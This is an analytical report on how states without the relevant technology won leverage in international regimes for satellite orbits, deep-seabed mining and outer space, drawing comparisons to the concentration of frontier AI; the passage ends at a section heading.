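# How states without frontier capability have won leverage over concentrated technologies

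## The three regimes, and why frontier AI is compared with them

Between the late 1950s and the 1990s, governments negotiated international rules for satellite orbits, for minerals on the deep seabed and for outer space as a whole. In each case only a few states had the relevant technology, such as rockets, satellites or equipment for lifting ore from the ocean floor. The others would still have to live with the results, and the law was unsettled enough that they had some chance of shaping it. Here, a leading state is one that has the technology or hosts the firms that have it, and a non-leading state is one that lacks the technology but feels the effects of its use.

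Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, puts most governments in a similar position. Developers in the United States and China build most of these models, but the effects reach everyone else. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can generate it, and if it can, the material can appear wherever people use the model.

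The comparison's one large flaw is that an AI model belongs to the company that trained it, while nobody owns the geostationary orbit or the deep seabed. A country with no satellites could therefore argue that it had as good a right to an orbital position as anyone.

### Satellite orbits

A satellite 35,786 km above the equator circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it appears fixed in the sky and an antenna can point at it without moving. This makes geostationary satellites the cheapest and most accessible kind for ordinary users, according to *WRS-22* from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and satellite frequencies. Each can reach about a third of the Earth's surface.

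Satellites at that height interfere with each other if they use the same frequencies too close together, so room to transmit is scarce even though physical room is plentiful. In Satellite Today's *Hot Orbital Slots* (2008), the telecommunications lawyer Maury Mechanick explained that the full circle holds 120 satellites in a given frequency band if they are 3 degrees apart, and 180 if they are 2 degrees apart. Operators can also put several satellites at one position if they have enough spectrum to divide among them, as Astra did with five. Capacity therefore depends on engineering, and early estimates of it varied widely. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* (1978) has figures from 180 to 1,800. Some positions are also more useful than others. A satellite for Europe or North America has to sit on the stretch of the ring that faces it, and those stretches are the crowded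 ones.

The ITU allocates frequencies to types of service, keeps the master register of who uses what, and requires governments to negotiate with their neighbours in orbit before a new satellite starts transmitting. It does not own or sell orbital positions. Except in bands it has planned in advance, it works on a first-come, first-served basis, so the good positions might be taken before a state with no satellites could afford one. Balleste recounts in *Space Horizons* that many such states asked for positions anyway, to keep for later.

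- 1963: At ITU's *Extraordinary Administrative Radio Conference to allocate frequency bands for space radiocommunication purposes*, 70 countries open about 15 per cent of the frequency table to space services, up from about 1 per cent. They also recommend that states share it on "principles of justice and equity".
- 1964: The United States launches Syncom-3, the first geostationary satellite.
- 1971: ITU's *World Administrative Radio Conference for Space Telecommunications (Geneva, 1971)* draws 101 countries, which rewrite the space sections of the Radio Regulations, the treaty on the use of radio frequencies.
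- 1976: A group of equatorial states, meeting in Bogotá, claims sovereignty over the stretches of orbit above its members' territory.
- 1977: ITU's *World Administrative Radio Conference for the Planning of the Broadcasting-Satellite Service* adopts a plan for television satellites that covers the whole world except the Americas. A regional conference deals with the Americas in 1983.
- 1979: ITU's *World Administrative Radio Conference (Geneva, 1979)* decides to convene further conferences to plan space services.
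- 1985 and 1988: A conference on the geostationary orbit, in two sessions, produces a plan with an allotment for every member state. An allotment is an orbital position, with frequencies, that the plan holds for a country whether or not it has a satellite.

### Minerals on the seabed

Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized lumps of rock that lie on or half-buried in the ocean floor, typically 4,000 to 6,000 metres down. They consist mostly of manganese and iron compounds, with smaller amounts of nickel, copper and cobalt that have drawn much of the commercial interest. They grow by at most 10 mm in a million years, according to Belgium's economics ministry, FPS Economy, so the stock is effectively fixed. The most abundant known deposits are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which Ocean Mining Intel's *The 5-Minute Briefing* describes as a plain of about 4.5 million square kilometres between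 Hawaii and Mexico. Other rich fields lie in the central Indian Ocean and off Peru.

Much of this seabed is outside every state's jurisdiction, and lawyers call that part the Area. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), a treaty body in Kingston, Jamaica, licenses and regulates mining there, and must do so for the benefit of humankind as a whole. It has issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. The ISA has not yet finished the rules that would allow commercial mining.

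- 1873: The HMS Challenger expedition finds nodules on the deep seabed, the first on record according to IISD's *International Seabed Authority*.
- 1967: Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposes that the General Assembly treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, a resource that belongs to no state and that states manage and share for all.
- 1970: The General Assembly adopts the principle in a declaration.
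- 1973: The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opens.
- 1982: The conference adopts the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI contains the mining rules and provides for the ISA.
- 1990: UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar opens informal talks on objections to Part XI, which came mostly from industrialised countries. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* lists 15 meetings over the next four years.
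- 1993: On 16 November the Convention receives its sixtieth ratification or accession, enough to bring it into force a year later.
- 1994: On 28 July the General Assembly adopts an Agreement that overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. The Convention enters into force on 16 November, and the ISA comes into being.
- 1996: The Agreement enters into force on 28 July.
- July 2026: The ISA's council meets and postpones the mining rules, as reported in Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.
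- August 2026: Two mining contractors, NORI and TOML, have a case under way against the ISA before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law of the sea tribunal. It is the first contentious case in the chamber's history, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

### Outer space

Even states without rockets had a stake in space law. Rockets and satellites can fall on another country's territory. Satellites photograph every country they pass over, and some can broadcast television directly into homes without the consent of the country's government. In the early 1960s, it was also unclear whether the first country to reach the Moon could claim it.

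These questions went to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), a UN General Assembly committee where states negotiated the space treaties. The best known of these is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I makes space free for all states to explore and use, and requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries, "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development". Pardo gave his speech on the seabed in the same year.

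Developing states had by then organised themselves into the Group of 77 (G77), which 77 of them formed in 1964 at a UN conference on trade and development in Geneva. The group has no formal powers. Its members agree on a common position and then argue for it in whichever UN body is dealing with the matter.

- 1958: The General Assembly adopts a resolution that recognises the peaceful use of space as a common interest of humanity, and sets up COPUOS on a temporary footing. It makes the committee permanent in 1959.
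- 1967: The Outer Space Treaty opens for signature in January and enters into force in October.
- 1968 to 1975: Three further treaties follow, on the rescue of astronauts, on liability for damage by space objects and on the registration of launches.
- 1979: The General Assembly adopts the Moon Agreement, which applies the idea of common heritage to the Moon and its resources. It enters into force in 1984.
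- 1986: The General Assembly adopts principles on observing other countries' territory from space.

### Leverage and three tests of success

Leverage is the ability to change what a leading state agrees to or does by altering what it stands to gain or lose. Under this definition, votes count as leverage but a good speech does not, even if it helps to gather them.

Success is harder to define, because a gain can appear in the agreed text, in leading states' conduct or in the benefits that non-leading states receive, and it can easily appear in one without the others. The satellite rules show a gain in the text. Article 44 of the ITU Constitution requires members to bear in mind that frequencies and orbits are "limited natural resources" and to use them so that countries may have "equitable access", and it also mentions the special needs of developing countries. This wording is about as favourable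 as a state with no space programme could have hoped for, but it does not by itself give that state a satellite in orbit.

Seabed mining is the current example for the conduct test. Under the Convention, the ISA licenses mining in the Area. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has instead applied to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, under an American statute, for a licence to explore and a permit to mine in international waters. It expects a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The United States has never joined the Convention, which may be a good legal answer to complaints about the permit. But the conduct test concerns what leading states do, whatever they have signed, so granting the permit would count as a failure.

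Benefits can be quite small. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources offered four places for training at sea to candidates from developing states. The International Seabed Authority's notice, *BGR (PMN) At-Sea Training Programme 2027* (2026), ties the offer to the institute's 2006 exploration contract. This training falls far short of a share in the proceeds of mining, of which there are none yet.

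Even a clear pass on one of these tests does not prove that leverage caused the outcome. Leading states wanted orderly use of frequencies for their own satellites, and might have agreed to some of the same language even if other states had no leverage.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong, using a list hand-picked by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. South Korea's science ministry has since given higher figures for the same year (59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea), probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to the list, but the ranking is the same. Notable models are not necessarily frontier models, so the count, if anything,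 overstates how close the countries below the top two are to the frontier.

The gap in money is wider still. Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed investment. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. With that money included, China looks less far behind the United States, but other countries are no closer. In 2026 five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects, much of it for AI. In its July 2026 tender for large AI computing centres, the European Union offers up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

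Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The estimate is based on incomplete records of who owns which chips.

Developers own their models, so they and their governments can control access to them. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers offered 45 through an interface that keeps the model on servers they control, and released 80 without their training code. In June 2026 a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. No state could have cut off access to the geostationary orbit in this way. The control is incomplete, however, because some developers publish their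 models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. Chinese firms offer near-frontier models this way at very low cost.

Some governments outside the two leading states are weaker than others. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models where they are made, but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some say in how others deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. They count a developer as frontier if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold from a 2025 Californian law. France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but published estimates put both below the threshold.

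Other writers use the term only for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. That would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study. The rest of the sample is South Africa; Peru, Chile and Brazil in Latin America; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and India in Asia; the United Arab Emirates and Israel in the Middle East; Britain, Switzerland, Germany, France and the European Union; and Canada and Australia. The researchers chose the sample partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so inclusion doesn't indicate leverage. The Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, is included only as a member of the EU.

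## Working out what the leading states need from others

A negotiator for a state without the technology should first work out what the leading state would lose if other governments refused to cooperate. If the leading state would do almost as well with no agreement as with the deal on offer, other states can do little more than appeal to fairness.

### Krasner's comparison

In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner compared four areas of international communications: broadcasting across borders, remote sensing (observing the ground from satellites), the allocation of radio spectrum, and telecommunications such as telephone and satellite links. States had built working international rules for spectrum and telecommunications but not for broadcasting or remote sensing, although the UN General Assembly had adopted non-binding principles on remote sensing.

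Krasner attributed the difference to power. In broadcasting and remote sensing, a few states had most of the capability and governments disagreed about basic principles, so the stronger states did as they pleased. In spectrum and telecommunications, no state could settle the distribution alone, and every state, including the strongest, would have been worse off without rules.

States that all need rules can still disagree about which rules to adopt. Before the 1970s, governments mostly wanted to keep radio stations off each other's frequencies and cared less about who got which, so spectrum caused little conflict. New technologies then changed what states wanted and what they could do. Everyone still preferred some rules to none, but each set of rules favoured some states over others. Krasner argued that the later disputes were about where to settle on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements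 in which no state can gain unless another loses, and that relative bargaining power decided them. A leading state's need for cooperation therefore gets other states a set of rules, but doesn't guarantee them a good share.

### Why interference made the difference

A satellite camera works whether or not the country below has agreed to it. A government can jam a foreign broadcast on its own territory, but the sender loses little by carrying on. A communications satellite is more exposed because its signal is very weak after travelling 36,000 km to the ground, and its receiver picks up whatever reaches it on the same frequency. A state without rockets can therefore disrupt the link with a transmitter on the ground.

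Even strong states have trouble stopping satellite interference. According to the ITU Radio Regulations Board's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025), Russian military installations had interfered with French and Swedish satellites, and the interference with the Swedish ones was continuing. Russia also complained that interference from Ukrainian territory had affected three of its satellites since March 2022. Ukraine replied that the reports were too vague to identify the frequencies, and that most looked out of date.

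Most interference is accidental, and ITU coordination exists to prevent it. Karina (2024), in *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*, and ITU set out the procedure for bands without a plan:

1. A government files a request for its operator's satellite network with the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau. It has to coordinate with governments that filed earlier, and later applicants have to coordinate with it.
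2. The Bureau has four months to check the request against the frequency table, identify the governments it may affect and publish it. In late 2025 a backlog meant that this was taking longer.
3. Other governments have four months to comment. If the possible clash is between two geostationary networks, the Bureau's list determines who must negotiate, and governments can ask to add or remove a name. If it is between a satellite and stations on the ground, a government that says nothing counts as unaffected.
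4. The governments must negotiate. One that objects has to send the technical data behind its objection and suggest a solution.
5. The applicant notifies the final frequencies for entry in the Master Register, and must bring them into use within seven years of the start of the process. For a geostationary network, a satellite able to use them has to stay at the stated position for 90 days in a row.

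The leading states wanted full recognition for their entries because other governments must take a fully recognized entry into account when they assign their own frequencies.

States without satellites can also object, because the procedure protects ground stations in shared bands, including those due to start operating within three years. They cannot veto an entry in the register, however. If negotiations fail, the applicant can still request one by showing that it tried to negotiate, on condition that it eliminates any harmful interference it causes. An objector can only deny the applicant a secure entry in place of this conditional one, though that might matter a great deal to whoever is paying for the satellite.

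The ITU procedure is first come, first served, so it also gives countries that filed early leverage over a country launching its first satellite. The rules require both sides to make every possible effort to overcome difficulties. ITU describes this as a way to help newcomers, but an obligation to try is hard to enforce. An early filing can also lapse if its holder misses a deadline. Nigeria missed its December 2024 deadline for a satellite network at 9.5° West, and in November 2025 ITU's Radio Regulations Board again refused to keep the filing alive.

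### The other needs

Leading states and their firms also needed secure title, ground sites, markets and recognition. The table shows how other states can withhold each of these, what they lose by doing so, and how a leading state might get around the refusal.

| Need | How others withhold it | What withholding costs them | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from interference | Transmit without coordinating, or object to a filing | Disruption to their own satellite links, and retaliation | Change frequency or position, or accept a conditional entry |
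| Secure title for investors | Contest the claim in a treaty body or court | Legal effort, and any fees or training the project would have brought | A licence under national law |
| Ground sites | Refuse a lease, or raise the rent | Lost rent and jobs | A site in another country |
| Markets | Refuse a licence to sell the service | Their own users go without it | Sell elsewhere, or serve users illegally |
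| Recognition | Stay out of the treaty, or reject claims made outside it | Less say in the rules if they stay out | Mutual recognition among a few allies |

A seabed miner needs secure legal title because it has to pay for surveys, ships and collecting machines before it sells any ore, and a lender will want to know that nobody else can claim the site. Satellite operators had the same concern once their systems were running. As the economist Levin recounts in *Latecomer Cost Handicap*, several developing countries proposed at a UN space conference in 1982 that certain developed countries vacate the C-band, the lowest of the satellite bands, and move to higher ones. Rain weakens signals more in the higher bands, so the next one up, Ku, could need six times the power for the same service, or three times with better signal processing. Among American domestic satellites, a relay channel cost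 about $930,000 a year in Ku-band and $386,000 in C-band, although the Ku-band figure is based on only four satellites, and another estimate put the extra cost at no more than 30 per cent.

To protect their investments, the developed countries strongly resisted the proposal, which was withdrawn on Brazil's initiative. They plainly valued secure use of the band, but they already had it. The developing countries were asking them to give something up and had nothing comparable to offer in return. An investor's need for title gives other states leverage mainly before the investor has secured it.

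Ground sites are valuable when few other places will do. An antenna can only reach a satellite that is above its horizon, so some stations have to be in particular regions. The best-documented payments for location are for military bases. Djibouti has used its location to obtain substantial payments from France, the United States, Japan and China (Snidal, Hale and colleagues, 2024, *The power of the "weak" and international organizations*). Having several possible tenants presumably helps it negotiate.

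Refusing market access only works if the government can enforce the refusal. Iran has not authorised Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, but people in Iran use its terminals anyway. Iran complained to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board about Norway, which is responsible for the relevant filing. The Board noted that Starlink had recently disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area, so it evidently could locate them and switch them off. In November 2025 the Board strongly urged Norway to have the Iranian terminals disabled immediately. Norway had been unwilling to enforce the Board's earlier decisions without an explicit requirement in the rules. At that point the Board had sided with Iran, but Iran had not succeeded in getting the terminals disabled. If it had, its own residents would have lost access to the service.

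### The bargaining arithmetic

Suppose that an agreement is worth S in total. The leading state's fallback is a, and the other states' fallback is b. Neither side will accept less than its fallback, so what they have to bargain over is the gain from agreeing, S − a − b. If they split it evenly, the others receive:

b + (S − a − b)/2

Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total (S = 100) and the other states get nothing without it (b = 0). If the leading state can get 90 alone (a = 90), the agreement adds 10 and the others receive half of that, or 5. If it can get only 60 alone, the agreement adds 40 and the others receive 20. Their share is four times as large only because the leading state has more to lose without an agreement. If the leading state can get all 100 alone, there is no gain to divide and it has no reason to sign, which is roughly Krasner's account of remote sensing.

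The formula simplifies to (S − a + b)/2, so the others gain half a unit for each unit taken off the leading state's fallback or added to their own. In this model, a threat therefore improves their terms only if carrying it out would hurt the leading state more than it would hurt them. Suppose that refusing to coordinate would cut a from 90 to 60, but would also leave the others 10 worse off if talks failed, so that b = −10. They would then get 15 from an agreement, which is more than the 5 they would get without the threat but less than the 20 they would get if refusal did them no harm.

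The even split is the usual assumption in bargaining theory when both sides are equally patient and equally willing to take risks, but a poor country that needs revenue soon may be less patient and less willing to take risks. The model also treats "the others" as a single party, though each of them may prefer to leave the refusing to the rest, or may accept a private payment to stop. Nobody knows the true values of a and b, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate their own. The values can also change during talks. For example, better engineering can let a satellite tolerate more interference, which raises the leading state's fallback. The formula measures sovereignty and money on one scale, and it assumes that each side will deliver the share it promised. It is more useful for comparing two strategies than for predicting a result.

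### Whether votes and norms give weak states influence of their own

Krasner mainly criticized theorists who explain international institutions by the problems they solve, such as states' lack of reliable information about each other. One of them, Keohane (2010), maintains in *Stephen Krasner* that they disagreed about emphasis. Krasner conceded in the 1991 article that his argument did not logically contradict theirs, and they already took power into account. Institutions can move states towards the Pareto frontier, while power determines where on it they end up.

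Snidal and colleagues offer a stronger challenge, arguing that states with small economies and armies can still have other kinds of power. Some of their examples fit Krasner's view, though, because the power comes from others' need for a resource. Oil exporters acting together can move the world price, and the Democratic Republic of Congo used its 60 per cent of the world's coltan, an ore used in electronics, to obtain higher royalties from mining companies.

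Their examples of norms and procedures fit this pattern less easily. In climate negotiations, small island states gained influence by invoking principles that strong states had already accepted, such as making polluters pay. In the 1960s and 1970s, African, Caribbean and Pacific countries used arguments about sovereignty to keep a human-rights suspension clause out of their agreement with European countries. Brazil won two landmark cases at the World Trade Organization, against the United States and the European Union. In each case, the stronger side had already accepted the principle or rule that the weaker side used against it, and would have faced consequences for going back on it. In remote sensing, governments had no shared principle to invoke, so this kind of influence may have about the same limits as the kind Krasner describes.

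Powerful countries can also put pressure on how others vote. Snidal and colleagues describe states that avoid controversial votes in the General Assembly because they fear punishment for voting against a powerful country. At the ITU, each member has one vote. El-Moghazi and Whalley (2019), in *The International Radio Spectrum Management*, draw on 58 interviews with people involved in the ITU's radio work. They report that developing countries feel more powerful there than in bodies such as the Security Council. They also find that the dominant countries lobby for their own technologies and standards, and conclude that no single school of theory explains the regime. Feeling powerful is weak evidence of better outcomes, but it may encourage governments to attend and negotiate.

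The Board's own cases have had mixed results. It recorded an "almost total absence of progress" in stopping Italian FM stations from interfering with those of Italy's neighbours, including Slovenia and Malta. But after meetings with Jordan and Egypt in July 2025, Israel agreed to limit transmissions that had disturbed satellite-navigation receivers. It would make them only when there was an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for at most 15 minutes. By November there had been no further complaints. The Board could not compel either government, and the outcome seems to have depended on whether the government responsible wanted to settle.

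Institutions may matter more over a longer period. Krasner argued in 1982 that rules, once established, can change the interests and relative power of the states that made them. The Master Register is a plausible example. A government with many satellites registered would risk losing protection for all of them if it abandoned the system, so its fallback, a in the formula, is lower than it was before the register existed. The other states' share therefore rises, even though they have acquired no new technology. But the register also protects whoever filed first, which strengthens the leading states' hold on the positions they already occupy.

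## Making a claim before the technology is usable

The countries that wanted others to vacate the C-band in 1982 were asking for something operators had already paid for and were using. A state can ask for more while a resource is still out of reach, partly because distant gains are worth little today. If a leading state discounts future income at 5 per cent a year, it values 100 earned from a resource in twenty years at about 38 now.

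Leading states also don't yet know which of them will gain. Suppose two of them are racing for a resource worth 100, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each will spend 15 on the race. Racing is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to each on average. A rule that gives each of them 40 and leaves 20 for everyone else is better for both. Once one of them has won, the same rule would require the winner to give up 60, so the winner will probably refuse.

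In 1947, an American study group, the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, applied similar reasoning to Antarctica. It said the UN could take over the continent's administration fairly easily if it acted soon, because "none of the powers has yet acquired important interests" there (quoted in Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*, 2002).

The drawback of making a claim early is that leading states may agree only because the promise demands little of them at the time, and then interpret it narrowly when it demands more. The table compares four claims that non-leading states made or supported.

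| Claim | Wording | Timing | Supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Articles I and II (1967) | All states may use space, for the benefit of all countries, and none may appropriate it | Satellites in use, but nobody had reached the Moon | Both superpowers and many other states | Binding, but with no duty to share any particular benefit |
| Malta's seabed proposal (1967) | The deep seabed is the common heritage of mankind | Decades before commercial mining | 108 states voted for the 1970 Declaration, and none against | Became the basis of the seabed treaty |
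| Bogotá Declaration (1976) | Equatorial states own the orbit above them | Twelve years after the first geostationary satellite | Seven states | Rejected |
| Moon Agreement, Article 11 (1979) | The Moon and its resources are the common heritage of mankind | After the Moon landings, but long before any mining | The General Assembly adopted it, but few states ratified | In force for its parties, with no mining regime |

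### What the Outer Space Treaty gave away

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits national appropriation of space, including the Moon, by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The UN General Assembly had already endorsed the principle in 1961. *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) points out that the idea of space as a commons gained support when nobody knew which superpower would win the space race. Each could therefore see Article II as protection against the other claiming the Moon, and neither had to give up anything it already had.

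The treaty did not stop states from occupying orbital positions. In *Satellite Power System (SPS) International Agreements*, a legal study for the US Department of Energy, Grove (1978) concluded that placing a satellite in geostationary orbit was not appropriation and that the treaty did not end the first-come, first-served practice.

The benefit clause in Article I gave non-leading states less than they might have hoped for. Grove concluded that it expresses an aspiration, and that states would need further agreements before anyone could demand a share under it. Grove also found that the treaty has no procedure for settling disputes, so each government can decide for itself what counts as a benefit. The clause doesn't make clear whether it covers the results of exploration or only the activity, or whether states would have to share all of the results. The exploring state is also one of the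 "all countries" whose interests count. A weather or communications satellite could satisfy the clause just by being generally useful.

Article II has done better on the conduct test, since no government has claimed territory on the Moon. But it is also the part of the bargain that protected the superpowers from each other.

### Malta's proposal

Others had raised the idea of a common seabed before Malta did. President Lyndon Johnson warned in July 1966 against "a new form of colonial competition" and said that the ocean floor must remain "the legacy of all human beings". A year later the World Peace through Law Conference called the high seas the common heritage of mankind. In August 1967 Malta put the idea on the General Assembly's agenda. To give it practical effect, Malta proposed a treaty and an international agency that would control the seabed as a trustee for all countries.

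Arvid Pardo presented the case on 1 November. According to the verbatim record in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he began with an American congressman who had asked "why the rush?" The congressman thought existing law was reasonable and that new legal barriers would deter investment before anyone had developed the means to mine.

Pardo's answer relied on precedent. In 1945, when the United States had the technology to exploit its continental shelf, President Truman declared the shelf's resources to be under American jurisdiction. Other governments later accepted claims of this kind, so whoever acted first shaped the law. Pardo expected the same to happen on the ocean floor, and wanted governments to consider international control "before events take an irreversible course".

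He also gave different groups of states different reasons to agree. He told the major powers that weapons on the seabed would set off an arms race and provoke countermeasures, leaving neither side safer. He told mineral exporters that unrestricted mining would hold down their prices. He also presented enormous estimates of the wealth at stake, taken from a 1965 book by the mining engineer John Mero. The nodules of the Pacific alone supposedly held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. Mero put the cost of mining, shipping and processing at $28.50 a ton, and the value of the metals at $40 to $100.

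Pardo wrongly called commercial exploitation of the nodules imminent. As early as February 1968, UN Secretary-General U Thant reported that most people in the business thought the nodules' economic potential was highly uncertain and would probably remain so for years, if not for a decade or two. The mistake may have helped Malta. Governments paid attention because they expected mining soon, but mining was far enough off that few companies had investments to protect. The mistake also encouraged developing countries to expect revenue that has still not arrived.

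### Two resolutions and two very different votes

The UN General Assembly first responded in December 1967 with a cautious resolution, adopted unanimously. The resolution recognised a "common interest of mankind" in the seabed, not a common heritage, and set up a committee to study the subject.

Two years later a group of developing countries went further with a moratorium resolution, which the UN General Assembly (1969) adopted on 15 December. It declared that states and persons "are bound to refrain" from exploiting the deep seabed until an international regime existed, and that no claim there would be recognised in the meantime. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. Most industrialised states opposed the resolution, and the American delegate said that it had no binding legal effect, like almost any Assembly resolution.

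The next attempt was a statement of principles, but the Sea-Bed Committee, which prepared the Assembly's work on the subject, failed to agree on a text in 1970. Its chairman, Shirley Amerasinghe of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), then consulted the members informally and produced a draft that reflected, in his words, "the highest degree of agreement attainable". On 17 December 1970 the Assembly adopted it by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

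The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) makes four commitments that matter here:

- The seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources are the common heritage of mankind.
- No state or person may appropriate any part of it, or acquire rights incompatible with the future international regime.
- That regime will govern all exploration and exploitation.
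- A widely agreed treaty will set up the regime and ensure that states share the benefits equitably, with particular regard to developing countries.

Opposition fell from 28 votes to none largely because the Declaration asked for less than the moratorium. It promised a treaty whose terms everyone could still negotiate, rather than telling companies to wait. The United States had also moved towards this position on its own in May 1970, when President Nixon proposed that states renounce claims to seabed resources beyond a water depth of 200 metres and treat those resources as common heritage. Miners would pay royalties, to be used particularly for economic aid to developing countries.

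The broad vote hid a disagreement about what states could do before the treaty existed. The G77 argued that the Declaration had ended any freedom to mine the deep seabed outside the future regime. The United States replied that mining was still a lawful use of the high seas and that the Declaration contained no moratorium. Both sides could defend their readings because the drafters had left out the explicit interim ban of 1969. The two sides were still arguing in 1978, and in 1980 the United States passed its own law on seabed mining.

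The Declaration still had more effect than most statements of principle. On the same day, the Assembly decided to convene a conference on the law of the sea in 1973 and instructed the Sea-Bed Committee to draft treaty articles based on the Declaration. Nandan, a Fijian delegate to the talks who later chaired the G77, and colleagues find most of its principles in Part XI of the 1982 Convention, especially Articles 136 to 149. Because the drafters had formal instructions to use the Declaration, this overlap is good evidence that the early claim shaped the later text.

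### The Bogotá argument

In October 1975 Colombia told the General Assembly that it owned the segment of geostationary orbit above its territory. Ecuador and Panama took similar positions in 1976, and delegates from eight equatorial countries met in Bogotá at the end of that November.

Seven states made the claim in the resulting Declaration: Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire. Accounts differ on whether Brazil joined them, but the full signature block, reproduced by the Space Studies Institute, shows that Brazil's delegate signed as an observer ("Observateur du BRESIL"). An English translation in the Institute's collection lists Brazil with the other signatories without comment.

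Their argument ran as follows:

1. The orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, so it is a physical feature of the planet and not part of outer space.
2. It is also a scarce natural resource, as the ITU's own rules acknowledge.
3. UN resolutions recognise the permanent sovereignty of peoples over their natural resources, so each equatorial state owns the segment above it.
4. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty does not apply, because there is no agreed definition of outer space.
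5. Anyone who wants to keep a satellite in a segment therefore needs the consent of the state below. Satellites already there have no right to stay.

The seven states did not object to satellites passing through on their way elsewhere, and they accepted that segments above the high seas were the common heritage of mankind.

They also had a grievance that did not depend on the physics. Industrialised countries were filling the orbit, and developing countries could not afford to follow. The Declaration called this a "technological sharing-out" that amounted to appropriation by the states with rockets, under the name of non-appropriation. It added that developing countries had lacked adequate scientific advice when states drafted the 1967 treaty. The complaint has some force, because a satellite can hold a position for years, and its replacement can then take over, without anyone claiming to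 own the position.

### The replies

The gravity argument is too broad. If dependence on the Earth's gravity made an orbit national territory, the equatorial states would have had to claim the paths of the Moon and every low satellite as well. That gravity also comes from the mass of the whole planet, not from the country below. The Sun and the Moon pull geostationary satellites out of position too, and operators have to burn fuel to keep them in place. Grove describes the orbit as a corridor in which satellites differ slightly in height, speed and tilt. Some governments objected at the UN that a satellite does not stay at exactly the same point, so it is not fixed above a country the way a radio mast is.

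The legal replies were stronger. States had not agreed where space begins, but they didn't need an exact boundary to tell that an orbit at 36,000 km was in space. Many satellites already flew far lower without formal objection from the governments below, and lawyers took this as evidence of a customary rule that orbiting satellites are in outer space. The Space Studies Institute records that Ecuador and Uganda were also parties to the Outer Space Treaty by the start of 1978. St. John's *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* argues that the treaty's Article II has become customary law and so also binds states outside the treaty.

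The resolutions on natural resources did little to support the equatorial states' claim to the geostationary orbit. According to the Space Studies Institute, one resolution that the Bogotá Declaration cited covered resources on land and at sea, but not in air or space. Other governments also argued that a claim of sovereignty requires effective occupation, and the equatorial states had not occupied any part of the orbit.

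Calling the orbit a natural resource could have backfired on the equatorial states by weakening the main rule against permanent occupation. Grove notes that some lawyers thought Article II's ban on appropriation did not cover natural resources. On that view, a leading state could keep a satellite at one position for 30 years without breaking the treaty.

At the ITU's 1977 conference on broadcasting satellites, the seven equatorial states entered a formal statement of their claim in the Final Protocol. The Space Studies Institute reports that they did not consider themselves bound by decisions to place satellites in their segments of geostationary orbit, and reserved the right to act to protect their position. In COPUOS, the UN space committee, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Australia, Mexico and Iran all rejected the claim. Losing Mexico and Iran mattered because the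 seven had presented their case as one for developing countries. Most such countries wanted a fair share of a common resource, and would have gained little if a few equatorial states had controlled access to it.

### Whether Bogotá changed the later wording

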